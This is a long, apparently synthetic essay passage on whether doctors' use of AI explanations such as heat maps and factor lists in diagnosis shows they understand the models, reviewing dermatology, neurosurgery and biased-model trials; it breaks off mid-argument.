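# Whether experts' use of explanations in high-stakes decisions yields scientific understanding of learned models

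## What does it mean to understand a learned model?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that develops ways to show people why a program gave a particular output. Much of the work focuses on medicine, criminal justice and lending, where professionals increasingly receive a program's advice when making decisions with serious consequences. In a typical radiology case, a doctor opens a chest X-ray and the software displays "pneumonia, 82 percent" beside it, with a red and yellow patch over the lower right lung. The patch is a heat map, or saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that most influenced the output.

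The doctor now has the output and, if the heat map is accurate, knows that something in the lower right lung affected it. She does not know whether that was the cloudy area she would have pointed to herself, the edge of a rib, or a cable lying across the patient's chest. She also does not know what the output would have been if the cloudy area were half the size, or if the image had come from another scanner. And she has no independent evidence that the heat map is accurate. Experiments can show whether professionals in her position come to understand the program or merely accept its advice, but only once "understand" is clearly defined.

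### Learned models and written rules

A hospital committee can write a rule that gives a patient one point each for being over 65, breathing fast and being confused, and requires staff to call a senior doctor when the total reaches two. Anyone can read the rule, and the committee can explain why it included confusion. Nobody writes the rule that a learned model uses. Engineers choose a general form of calculation with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, and supply examples with known answers, such as X-rays that radiologists have labelled. A fitting procedure then adjusts the numbers to match the outputs to the labels as closely as it can.

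The engineers can describe that procedure in full and still not know which features of an X-ray the finished model uses. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) argues that examining the training data and every number in a deep neural network, the layered kind of model behind most image software, would not be enough to understand its specific decisions.

Fitting also favours any feature that predicts the answer in the training examples, even if it has no proper bearing on the answer. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists by Durak, Aktas and colleagues, collects cases of models that detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it, and of pneumonia models whose output depends on signs that the X-ray came from a portable machine.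 The collapsed-lung models do well in testing but fail on patients who don't have a drain yet, who most need the diagnosis.

### The kinds of explanation

In this field, an explanation is anything a person sees as an account of why a model gave an output. The word covers very different things. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which describe a model's overall behaviour. It also separates explanations that engineers produce after training a model from models that people can read directly.

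A factor list gives each input a number for its influence on one output. The two dominant methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results near that case. SHAP divides the output among the inputs using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. A heat map shows how much each region of an image influenced the output. Grad-CAM, a common method for making heat maps, works backwards from the predicted label to a late layer of the network to estimate which regions contributed most. Its maps look coarse because it uses a late layer.

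A counterfactual image is the original image altered so that the model gives a different output. For example, a doctor might see a mammogram that the model rates high-risk beside a version with a smaller, smoother lesion that the model rates low-risk.

Readable models, such as a points table, a short decision tree or a sum of one-variable curves, need no separate explanation in principle because they can be inspected directly. But a rule list can run to hundreds of lines, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that calling a model "interpretable" is only a claim until someone has checked it. The newest kind of explanation is a written justification, which a language model can produce along with its answer, or a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations can produce for another model's output. Training the separate generator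 this way makes its text resemble human explanations but does not guarantee that the text describes the other model's calculation.

A small example shows how much a factor list conveys. Take an invented score for the risk that a patient will return to hospital within a month:

score = 0.5 × age + 8 × admissions in the past year + 0.2 × heart rate

The software flags anyone who scores 75 or more. The designers chose a reference patient for comparison, who scores 30 + 8 + 16 = 54. The doctor's patient scores 40 + 24 + 14 = 78.

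| Input | Weight | Reference patient | This patient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years | 0.5 | 60 | 80 | +10 |
| Admissions in the past year | 8 | 1 | 3 | +16 |
| Heart rate | 0.2 | 80 | 70 | −2 |

The contributions add up to 24, the gap between the two patients' scores. SHAP would give the same three figures with the same reference patient, because the score is a plain sum. The doctor who sees only the last column learns that previous admissions account for most of that gap.

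Suppose the doctor then asks what would have happened with two admissions instead of three. Under the formula, the score drops to 70 and the flag disappears. Another model could be identical except that it gives 8 points for up to one admission and 24 points for two or more. It would produce the same score and factor list for this patient, but with two admissions the score would stay at 78 and the flag would stay on. The list is accurate for both models, but the doctor can't tell from it how either would treat a slightly different patient. She would need the weights or many more cases.

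### Faithfulness and plausibility

The factor list above was at least correct, but many explanations come with no assurance of being correct. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities that readers easily confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to its reader, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model computes. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) cites a definition by Camburu under which an explanation can be faithful without offering good reasons for the right answer. For example, a faithful heat map for the collapsed-lung model would highlight the chest drain, and any radiologist would find it absurd.

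In the opposite case, an explanation points to exactly the region a radiologist would choose but reflects little of what the model learned. This is more worrying because nobody can detect it by looking at the explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues progressively replaced the learned numbers in trained image models with random ones. Several widely used heat-map methods kept producing similar maps, apparently because the maps followed edges and textures in the picture. A method that produces the same map for a trained model and a scrambled one does not show what the model learned.

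Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful to the model without relying on human judgment. They delete the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes, then delete the parts it marks as unimportant and see whether the output stays the same. Such tests are rare in practice. The same review reports a survey of radiology studies from 2016 to early 2021, in which only one of the 179 studies that offered some form of explanation used a formal measure of its quality. Some apparent tests of quality instead measure agreement with experts. One scored three kinds of heat map on whether their hottest point fell inside the lesion that experts had marked on mammograms, and the scores were only 0.41, 0.30 and 0.35 out of 1. A perfectly faithful map would also score badly if the model used the wrong region.

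Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. Because an explanation simplifies the model, a determined critic can always find an input on which it misleads. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given model and range of cases.

Experts may be poorly protected against explanations that are merely plausible. Ramachandram and colleagues report a finding by Han and colleagues (2023) that laypeople's trust followed the faithfulness of explanations, whereas domain experts' trust followed how well the explanations matched what they already knew. A radiologist's training equips her to judge whether a finding makes medical sense, but not to see how a program produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation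 for the model's actual reasoning. They call this possibly the worst case, since legal consequences follow.

### Five things that studies measure

Experiments on explanations use words such as "usefulness" and "interpretability" for results that differ greatly in what the participants did. The table separates five outcomes.

| Outcome | What the experimenter does | What a high score leaves open |
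|---|---|---|
| Liking | Asks people to rate explanations or choose the better of two | The explanation may be false |
| Trust | Asks people how much confidence they have in the model | The model may not deserve it |
| Reliance | Counts how often people follow the model's advice | They may follow wrong advice too |
| Decision accuracy | Compares people's decisions with the true answers | The advice alone may have done the work |
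| Understanding | Asks people what the model will output on new or altered inputs | People may be forecasting the true answer instead of the model's |

A radiologist working with the collapsed-lung model could score well on the first four rows. She likes the heat map because the drain runs beside the collapsed part of the lung, so the colours appear roughly where she expects. She says on a questionnaire that she trusts the model. She follows its advice, and her decisions are usually right because most of the test patients with a collapsed lung already have drains. But when asked what the model will do with a patient who has a collapsed lung and no drain, she gives the wrong answer.

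Trust is easy to confuse with reliance. Páez defines trust as a decision to accept a model's output and act on it, which covers both the state of mind and the action. He argues that explanations have no simple link to trust, because the decision depends on people's interests, resources and appetite for risk. Two doctors who know a model equally well may reasonably treat its advice differently, so how much a hospital's staff trust a model is a poor guide to how well they understand it.

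The last row of the table also needs care, because an expert can predict an accurate model's output by making the diagnosis herself. A correct prediction shows knowledge of the model only where the model errs or where its output depends on something a doctor would ignore.

### Understanding as the ability to answer "what if"

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science left the study of understanding to psychologists. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) recounts that Carl Hempel, whose work on explanation shaped the field, regarded understanding as a subjective by-product of scientific work. If he were right, a doctor's understanding of a model would be no more than her feeling that she understands it. Later philosophers tied understanding to an ability, which an examiner can test.

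Henk de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, argues that to understand a phenomenon is to be able to predict how it will behave using a theory that is intelligible to its users. According to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his criterion is that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. This is a modest demand for the hospital score. A doctor meets it if she can say, without doing the sum, that another admission pushes the score up sharply, another year of age barely moves it, and a slow heart rate will hardly ever remove a flag.

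De Regt requires an explanation to rest on an intelligible theory, fit the evidence and be consistent. The reviewer objects that a just-so story seems able to meet all three requirements. The objection also applies to heat maps, since "the model found the cloudy area" is a just-so story if nobody has tried a case that could refute it.

James Woodward (1997) sets a stricter requirement, that an explanation must show how the outcome would have changed under different conditions. It thereby answers what he calls "what if things had been different" questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. The pills do not explain the outcome, since it would have been the same without them. Similarly, a red patch on an X-ray does not explain a model's output if altering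 that part of the image leaves the output unchanged. The entry also notes that a true generalisation holds over a limited range. Hooke's law, for example, gives the force of a spring only until it is stretched too far. A doctor's understanding of a model may likewise hold for adults but fail for children.

Páez applies these ideas to learned models. He argues that someone who has heard that greenhouse gases warm the planet knows why it is warming, but doesn't understand why unless they can also say something about what would happen if all human activity ceased or a huge volcano erupted. Those answers require some knowledge of the atmosphere as a system. Páez concludes that understanding one output of a model similarly requires some grasp of the model as a whole. He thinks a simplified stand-in for a complicated model can provide this without being literally true, if its users know where it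 stops being reliable. A subway map is useful in the same way, since it distorts distances but still lets people find their way.

He is stricter about trial and error. He thinks that adjusting the inputs and watching the output gives a person only a weak basis for generalising, and that real "what if" reasoning draws on knowledge of how the model works. That seems right for someone who has changed an input five times, but too harsh for a doctor who has tried hundreds of changes and then correctly forecasts the model's output for patients unlike any she has tried. She has evidently learned something about what the output depends on.

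To understand a learned model is to grasp what its output depends on. A person shows this understanding by correctly saying what the model will do with new or altered inputs, and why. The reason matters because a person can sometimes predict the output well from a habit that will fail with the next group of patients.

A person can understand a model without learning anything about the world. Someone who knows that the collapsed-lung model detects drains understands the model very well but has learned nothing about lungs. Similarly, deleting an admission from a patient's record lowers the hospital score by 8 points but doesn't change the patient's health. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) is about learning about real phenomena by analysing a model. It cites Emily Sullivan's argument that what matters for this is "link uncertainty", meaning doubt about how the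 model connects to the phenomenon. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) presents her example, Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation. The model shows how individual preferences could divide a city, but it explains segregation in an actual city only if there is evidence that such preferences are at work there. Sullivan concludes that scientists can learn from a model without fully knowing how it works inside. A doctor who wants to know when an X-ray program will fail needs a different kind of understanding.

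### The argument from expert use

The case for studying real experts goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), who argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify the problem. Sorting letters by postal code does not require explanations. Scientific understanding is the first case they list that does. The person wants knowledge, but nobody can state in advance everything that would count as knowledge, so the best available approach is to ask for explanations that people can turn into knowledge. They also include safety and ethics, because no one can list every way a complex system might fail or discriminate.

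Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that their colleagues judged interpretability by a "you'll know it when you see it" standard, and they propose three levels of evaluation to replace it.

- Application-grounded evaluation puts domain experts to work on the real task, or on part of it: doctors diagnose patients, and the experimenter checks whether the explanation helps them catch errors or find new facts. The comparison should include explanations that humans wrote.
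- Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks and often laypeople. Participants choose the better of two explanations, forecast the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers score a stand-in for clarity, such as how few factors an explanation contains, after other experiments have shown that the stand-in is a good one.

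Evaluation with real experts is the most demanding level, and Doshi-Velez and Kim write that good performance there "gives strong evidence of success". They mean success at the system's intended objective, such as correct diagnosis in a hospital. Tasks in which people predict what the model will do belong one level down, among the simplified tasks, so a study can meet the highest standard without asking anyone about the model.

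It is tempting all the same to take experts' success as a sign that they have learned how the model works. Doshi-Velez and Kim do not spell out that inference, which needs four premises:

1. Experts on real tasks decide better with the model's output and an explanation than with the output alone.
2. The improvement comes from the content of the explanation, and not from the extra time or attention that people spend on a case when there is more to look at.
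3. The helpful content is information about what the model's output depends on.
4. An expert who uses such information correctly understands the model, at least in part.

If all four hold, experts' success with explanations is evidence that the explanations convey how the model works. In some cases, all four could hold. For example, a radiologist sees that the heat map highlights a chest drain, concludes that the model has detected the treatment instead of the disease, overrules it and turns out to be right. She has used a true fact about the model, and her medical knowledge let her see its importance, whereas a layperson might not have recognised the drain.

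Jacovi and Goldberg argue against the third premise with an imaginary system that classifies texts and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, so they accept right outputs more often than wrong ones and make better decisions. Yet the highlights don't reflect how the model reached any output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will help users in this way, so better decisions are no evidence of faithfulness.

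These users have learned something true, namely when to doubt the model, and in a clinic that might save lives. But they could not say what the model would do if a sentence in the text changed, and they would be wrong about why it did what it did. A defender of the inference who points to what they learned can show that the explanations are useful, but has given up the claim that they convey how the model works. The example is also invented and deliberately extreme, so it cannot show how often real explanations help indirectly. Finding out would require studies that ask experts about the model as well as the patient.

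The first premise needs its own evidence, from trials that compare experts who see only a model's output with experts who also see an explanation. A negative result would remove the support for the inference, but it would not prove that the experts understood nothing. A doctor may understand exactly how a model works and still have no better diagnosis than the model's.

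## Do explanations improve experts' decisions?

Testing whether explanations help doctors decide requires comparing their decisions under three conditions: alone, with the model's output, and with both the output and an explanation of it. The difference between the first two conditions shows how much the output helps. Only the difference between the second and third shows how much the explanation helps, because nothing else was added.

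Some researchers leave out the middle condition, in which experts see the model's output without an explanation. Suppose doctors diagnose 70 percent of cases correctly alone and 80 percent with an output and a heat map. The heat map may account for all ten points of the improvement or none of them. It may even have lowered accuracy by two points while the output raised it by twelve.

The order of the conditions matters too. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without heat maps and then again with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent. But they were also seeing every image for the second time, which may explain some of the gain. A heat map that highlights a nodule also shows the radiologist that the model has found something there, so it gives advice as well as an explanation.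 Experimenters can control for order by varying it or by randomly assigning each doctor to one condition, and they can control for advice by showing the model's output in both conditions.

### Two studies of dermatologists

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested 116 clinicians in all three conditions. The clinicians had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles (nevi) in magnified photographs. The model detected features that dermatologists already use, such as thick branching lines or black dots at the edge of the mole, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. In the third condition, the clinicians saw the names of these features and white outlines showing where the model had detected them. The model therefore did use the named features to reach its diagnosis, although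 the clinicians still couldn't see how the network detected each one.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas a clinician catches and the share of moles she correctly clears. A clinician who calls everything harmless scores 50 percent. Clinicians averaged 66.2 percent working alone, 72.3 percent with the model's output, and 73.2 percent when the explanation was added. The first increase was far too large to attribute to chance, but the second could be due to chance (P = 0.34). If explanations had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up about a third of the time. With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better than with the output alone, 34 did worse and 30 stayed the same.

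Although the explanations had little visible effect on how well the clinicians diagnosed, they raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12 percent and their trust in the model's by about 17 percent, compared with the plain output. The clinicians also agreed with the model slightly more often, on 79.5 percent of images instead of 77.1 percent, a statistically significant rise. On the images that the model got wrong, agreement rose from 63 to 67.9 percent, though that increase could have been chance.

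The same group got a better result in a second experiment. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. The dermatologists first saw the images with only the model's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images in the same order, this time with an explanation, and nobody told them that the images were the same. Balanced accuracy was 79.9 percent with the diagnosis alone and 82.7 percent with explanations (P = 0.013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

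The dermatologists' accuracy rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points, or a little less than half an image each, since one image counted for 6.25 points. Most participants worked at home while a webcam recorded their gaze, and their accuracy rose from 77.8 to 81.0 percent. Another 25 wore a more precise eye tracker on site, and their accuracy rose from 84.0 to 86.3 percent. The on-site gain was not statistically significant, but with so few people, only a much larger gain would have been significant.

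Chanda and colleagues give several possible reasons why the later study found a significant gain and the earlier one did not. The 2025 participants only had to diagnose, whereas the 2024 participants also rated their confidence and trust for every image. The later model was more accurate, with 86.5 percent balanced accuracy on its test images, compared with 81 percent for the earlier model. The later software also displayed only the explanation with the highest model confidence, while the earlier version listed every feature it had detected, including doubtful ones.

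The two results may not conflict. Gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points are both small and have wide margins of error, and a true benefit of one or two points would fit either study. The later gain may also be partly due to the order, since every dermatologist saw the explanations on the second pass. The researchers think this is unlikely to matter much, and cite studies in which doctors were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before. Those studies used radiology images and tested memory for particular images, not the effect of practising the task. The 2025 study also had no condition in which the dermatologists worked alone, so it can't show how much the model's output had already helped them.

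The eye-tracking results are another reason for caution. When the dermatologists agreed with the model, their gaze settled on an average of 14.2 points per image with the plain output and 16.7 with explanations. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. Some increase is inevitable because outlines and text add more to look at. But the dermatologists may also have examined the mole itself more closely, in which case the benefit came from extra attention, and anything that kept them looking might have produced it. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that eye tracking shows where people look but not why.

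If the gains came from the content of the explanations, the people who knew most about the features in them should have gained most. In the 2024 study, how regularly people examined magnified skin images correlated weakly (0.2) with their gain from explanations. The 2025 study measured experience by years as a dermatologist and found no such tendency. Because the two studies measured experience differently, the question remains open.

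### Neurosurgeons grading brain tumours

The third experiment used a conventional heat map. For *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of whom were still in training. They asked them to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from 25 MRI scans. Each scan showed either a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade tumour. Six neurosurgeons dropped out before the end.

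The neurosurgeons judged each scan alone, then could change their answer after seeing the model's answer and again after seeing a heat map. This procedure shows when people change their minds, but it also gives them three chances at the same scan. Average accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with the model's output and 88.5 percent with the heat map added. The first gain was statistically significant (P = 0.002). The second was not (P = 0.35), and its 0.8 points on a set of 25 scans amount to one extra correct answer for every five neurosurgeons.

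Jin and colleagues compared 16 methods and chose the heat map that reflected the model's calculation most faithfully, so a poor choice of heat map is unlikely to explain the result. They attribute it to the kind of information that a heat map contains. The colours marked regions of the brain but did not identify a clinical feature or give a reason, so the neurosurgeons had little to help them spot a wrong answer. For example, in two of the scans that the researchers reproduce, the neurosurgeons gave the heat map an average rating of 3.1 out of 10 on the scan that the model graded correctly and 4.1 on the one that it got wrong.

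The only significant gain among the three experiments came from dermatology. This may be because the dermatologists, unlike the neurosurgeons, received named features that they could check against the image. But the 2024 dermatology study used the same kind of explanation and found a gain about as small as the neurosurgeons'.

### Results across many studies

Reviews of the wider literature seem more encouraging. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. Of the 34 that directly measured the effect on decisions, 23 reported a positive effect, six mixed results, four no effect and one a negative effect.

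These figures are counts of studies and don't show how large each effect was or what it was compared with. Ud Din and colleagues accept two baselines, doctors using AI without explanations and doctors working without AI. They cite the neurosurgeon study as an example of a positive effect, with a rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent. But 5.2 of those six points came before anyone saw a heat map. The reviewers report this elsewhere in the paper, and add that 31 percent of the changes of mind that followed the heat maps were wrong. Someone who reads only the tally would take the study as support for explanations.

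The quality of the evidence is also low. The reviewers rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, and 33 of the 51 studies had ten or fewer. They judged the studies too different to combine in a meta-analysis, so there is no pooled estimate of the effect of explanations.

Ud Din and colleagues describe all 861 participants in the 51 studies as clinicians, but 118 of them took part in an experiment by Mertes and colleagues (2022) whose participants were not medical experts. At most 743 were therefore experts. This also weakens the review's most favourable finding, which concerns explanations that use examples, such as counterfactual images or similar past cases. The strongest evidence for these explanations is the Mertes experiment, in which non-experts preferred counterfactual images to heat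 maps and trusted them more. The evidence from doctors is much weaker. In one study of 16 readers by Cabitza and colleagues (2024), similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 percent.

Three of the eight studies with a low risk of bias tested how heat maps or other marks on an image affected doctors' diagnoses. One is the neurosurgeon study. In another, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model, and the clinicians were less accurate with the detailed versions than with the simplest output. In the third, Carlile and colleagues (2020) added a pneumonia model with heat maps to the daily work of 45 emergency doctors, who did not change their diagnoses in response. Because the doctors received the output and the heat map together, the study could not isolate the effect of the heat map. Still, none of the three studies supports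 the idea that marking regions on an image makes experts more accurate.

The review does not include either study by Chanda and colleagues, though they had more participants than most of the 51 studies it covers. Including them would add one positive and one null result, which would not change the overall findings much.

Evidence on medical AI as a whole follows a similar pattern. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) mapped 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found favourable results in 121. They warn against treating this as an estimate of how well such teams work, because the studies measured very different things, often in artificial settings. Explanations or displays of the model's uncertainty featured prominently in 53 studies. In 38 of these, researchers reported that explanations made the model easier to interpret and diagnoses more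 accurate. In 22, including some of the same studies, they found that the format mattered because some explanations added mental effort or led doctors to rely on the model too much.

The evidence suggests that a model's output often helps experts, while an explanation adds little. The average gain from explanations was under three points in each of the three main experiments and significant in only one. The first premise of the argument from expert use is that experts decide better with an explanation than with the output alone. That premise therefore has some support from one set of dermatologists and little elsewhere.

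### Accuracy gains without understanding

Even a large gain would be weak evidence that the experts understood the model. In all three main experiments, the model did better than the experts did without an explanation. When a model is better than the person it advises, following it more often will tend to make that person more accurate, whatever her reason for following it.

| Study | Experts alone | With output | With output and explanation | Model alone |
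|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 81% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | Not measured | 79.9% | 82.7% | 86.5% |
| Jin and colleagues | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | 88.0% |

The dermatology models' scores come from their full test sets, and the brain tumour model's from the same 25 scans that the neurosurgeons read.

If the model is right 81 percent of the time and a clinician is right 66.2 percent of the time, she could ignore the explanations, copy the model on a random half of the images, and score 73.6 percent on average. That is slightly better than the 73.2 percent that the real clinicians in the 2024 study scored with explanations. She would match that score by copying the model on about 47 percent of images, and would match the 72.3 percent they scored with the plain output by copying it on about 41 percent. A slightly greater willingness to copy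 the model would therefore account for the whole difference between the clinicians' two scores.

Real clinicians don't decide at random, and those in the study may well have used the explanations more intelligently than that. But the accuracy figures would look the same whether they did or not. To tell the difference, researchers need to count what people do when the model is right separately from what they do when it is wrong.

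The neurosurgeons' results are even closer to what copying the model would produce. A neurosurgeon who adopted the model's answer on every scan would score 88.0 percent, between the 87.7 and 88.5 percent they achieved. Jin and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the neurosurgeons converging on the model's answers, since they changed their own answers only when the model disagreed.

A more accurate model improves decisions only if experts are willing to follow its advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, before and after seeing a model's advice. In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was initially wrong and the model was right, but the dermatologist switched only 139 times. In another 569 cases,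 the dermatologist was initially right and the model was wrong, and the dermatologist switched 82 times. The advice therefore produced a net gain of 57 correct answers in 5,352 decisions, or about one percentage point.

These dermatologists mostly stuck to their first answer, rejecting bad advice 86 percent of the time and good advice 90 percent of the time, so their high rate of rejecting bad advice doesn't show good judgment. An explanation that made them more willing to switch could have raised their accuracy considerably without teaching them anything about the model. The same explanation would have added almost nothing for people who already followed the model nearly all the time. The size of an accuracy gain thus depends heavily on how stubborn the experts were to begin with.

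A team that beats both the expert and the model, which researchers call complementarity, would be more impressive, because an expert who copies the model at random can never do better than the better of the two. Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which full complementarity was uncommon, and Jin and colleagues did not find it among the neurosurgeons. Even complementarity would not prove that the experts understood the model. A dermatologist who knows which moles she finds hard could defer to the model on those and keep her own answer on the rest. If the model did well on the hard ones, she would beat both the model and her unaided self without knowing anything about how it works.

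### The reply that patients need better decisions

A doctor might answer that none of this matters, because patients with melanoma need someone to find it and gain nothing from their dermatologist's insight into a neural network. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone worked out how it relieved pain. According to Chanda and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues make a similar argument, that thorough testing, both at the hospital where engineers developed a model and elsewhere, can show that it is reliable without the problems that explanations bring.

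This reply is a strong argument about what hospitals should use. If explanations reliably let dermatologists catch more melanomas, it would be wrong to withhold them because nobody had passed a test on how the model works. But the reply doesn't support the claim that experts learn how the model works from using it. People who give this reply concede that experts may not learn this and consider that acceptable.

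The reply also sets a demanding standard, because if only results count, an explanation has to improve on the model's output alone. The evidence is weakest on this point. The results that matter are then patients' health outcomes, which researchers seldom measure. Ud Din and colleagues found no imaging study that measured the effects of explanations on patients' health. In the 2025 dermatology study, half the images showed melanomas and every mole had been suspicious enough for a biopsy. Most moles seen in a clinic are plainly harmless, so a gain on the study's images might shrink or disappear in practice.

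A model's accuracy can also change when it is used in a new place. The model in the 2025 study had a balanced accuracy of 86.5 percent on test images from the same sources as its training data, but only 76.9 percent on images from a clinic excluded from training. Dermatologists who learned to follow it more often in the first setting might make worse decisions in the second. The clinic could discover the drop without understanding the model, by testing it on its own patients, as Ghassemi and colleagues would recommend. But the test would only measure average accuracy across those patients. To predict which future patients the model is likely to get wrong, the dermatologists would need some idea of what its output depends on.

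## Do explanations show experts that a model is wrong?

Explanations that add little to average accuracy could still be valuable if they alert experts to a model's mistakes. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union similarly want professionals who receive a program's advice to be able to check its basis and reject it when it is wrong.

### What regulators expect of professionals

In the United States, software that helps doctors choose a diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016, Congress exempted programs that advise health professionals if they meet four conditions. One is that the program must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. In its current guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*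 (2026), the FDA advises makers to describe in plain language the program's inputs, the data behind it and how developers built and tested it. The agency adds that doctors can more easily review a recommendation if they can see how the program applied its logic to their patient.

The FDA worries about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software did not prompt her. The agency reasons that a doctor in a hurry has no time to review the software's advice, so it does not exempt software for urgent decisions. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, the agency already excluded such software from the exemption before 2026, but under a different condition. The revision made urgency part of the condition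 about independent review but did not settle which decisions count as urgent.

The exemption from FDA supervision never covers programs that analyse medical images, so an X-ray program cannot qualify by adding a heat map. Such programs are still a good test of the idea behind the exemption, because researchers can build a faulty one and see whether doctors notice.

The EU's AI Act contains a similar expectation in its article on human oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces as it stood in July 2026. Makers of high-risk systems will have to enable the people who oversee them to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system when necessary. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems,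 including those used in the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products such as medical devices.

The American condition concerns what software is intended to make possible, so experiments are needed to find out whether doctors who can review the basis of bad advice recognise it as bad.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for a vignette study, which uses written cases instead of live practice. Each case described a patient with acute respiratory failure and included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely each of three conditions was to have caused the respiratory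 failure: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways).

The clinicians first judged two cases without a model, as a baseline, and then six with a model's ratings of the three conditions. The ratings came from a reasonably accurate standard model in three of the six cases and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the ratings and 226 to see a heat map as well.

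The clinicians got 73.0 percent of their judgments right at baseline. The table shows how the ratings changed that figure, with a 95 percent interval giving the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
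| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Each clinician made nine judgments with the biased model, three for each patient, so a fall of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that the fall came mainly from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients did not have.

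The biased ratings did about four times as much harm as the standard ones did good. If the same effects held in a hospital, ratings without heat maps would do more harm than good once more than about one in five were biased. With heat maps, the threshold would be about one in three, but that improvement depends on small differences that the trial could not measure precisely.

Jabbour and colleagues estimate that the heat maps recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may therefore have done nothing, or they may have prevented more than half of the loss, but they did not come close to preventing all of it. If the clinicians had been using the heat maps to spot bad ratings, they should have benefited much more with the biased model, which gave them more errors to catch, than with the standard one. But the estimated benefit was 2.3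 points with the biased model and 1.5 with the standard one.

### What the clinicians had to work out

The heat maps were not subtle. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they showed the biased model relying entirely on parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the patient's illness, and that her team had expected clinicians to notice. In the age example, the heat map highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in people over 80. A clinician who saw the colours over an elderly patient's bones had to reason as follows:

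1. The colours show what influenced the rating. They do not mark signs of disease.
2. The coloured area is bone, and thin bone is no evidence of pneumonia.
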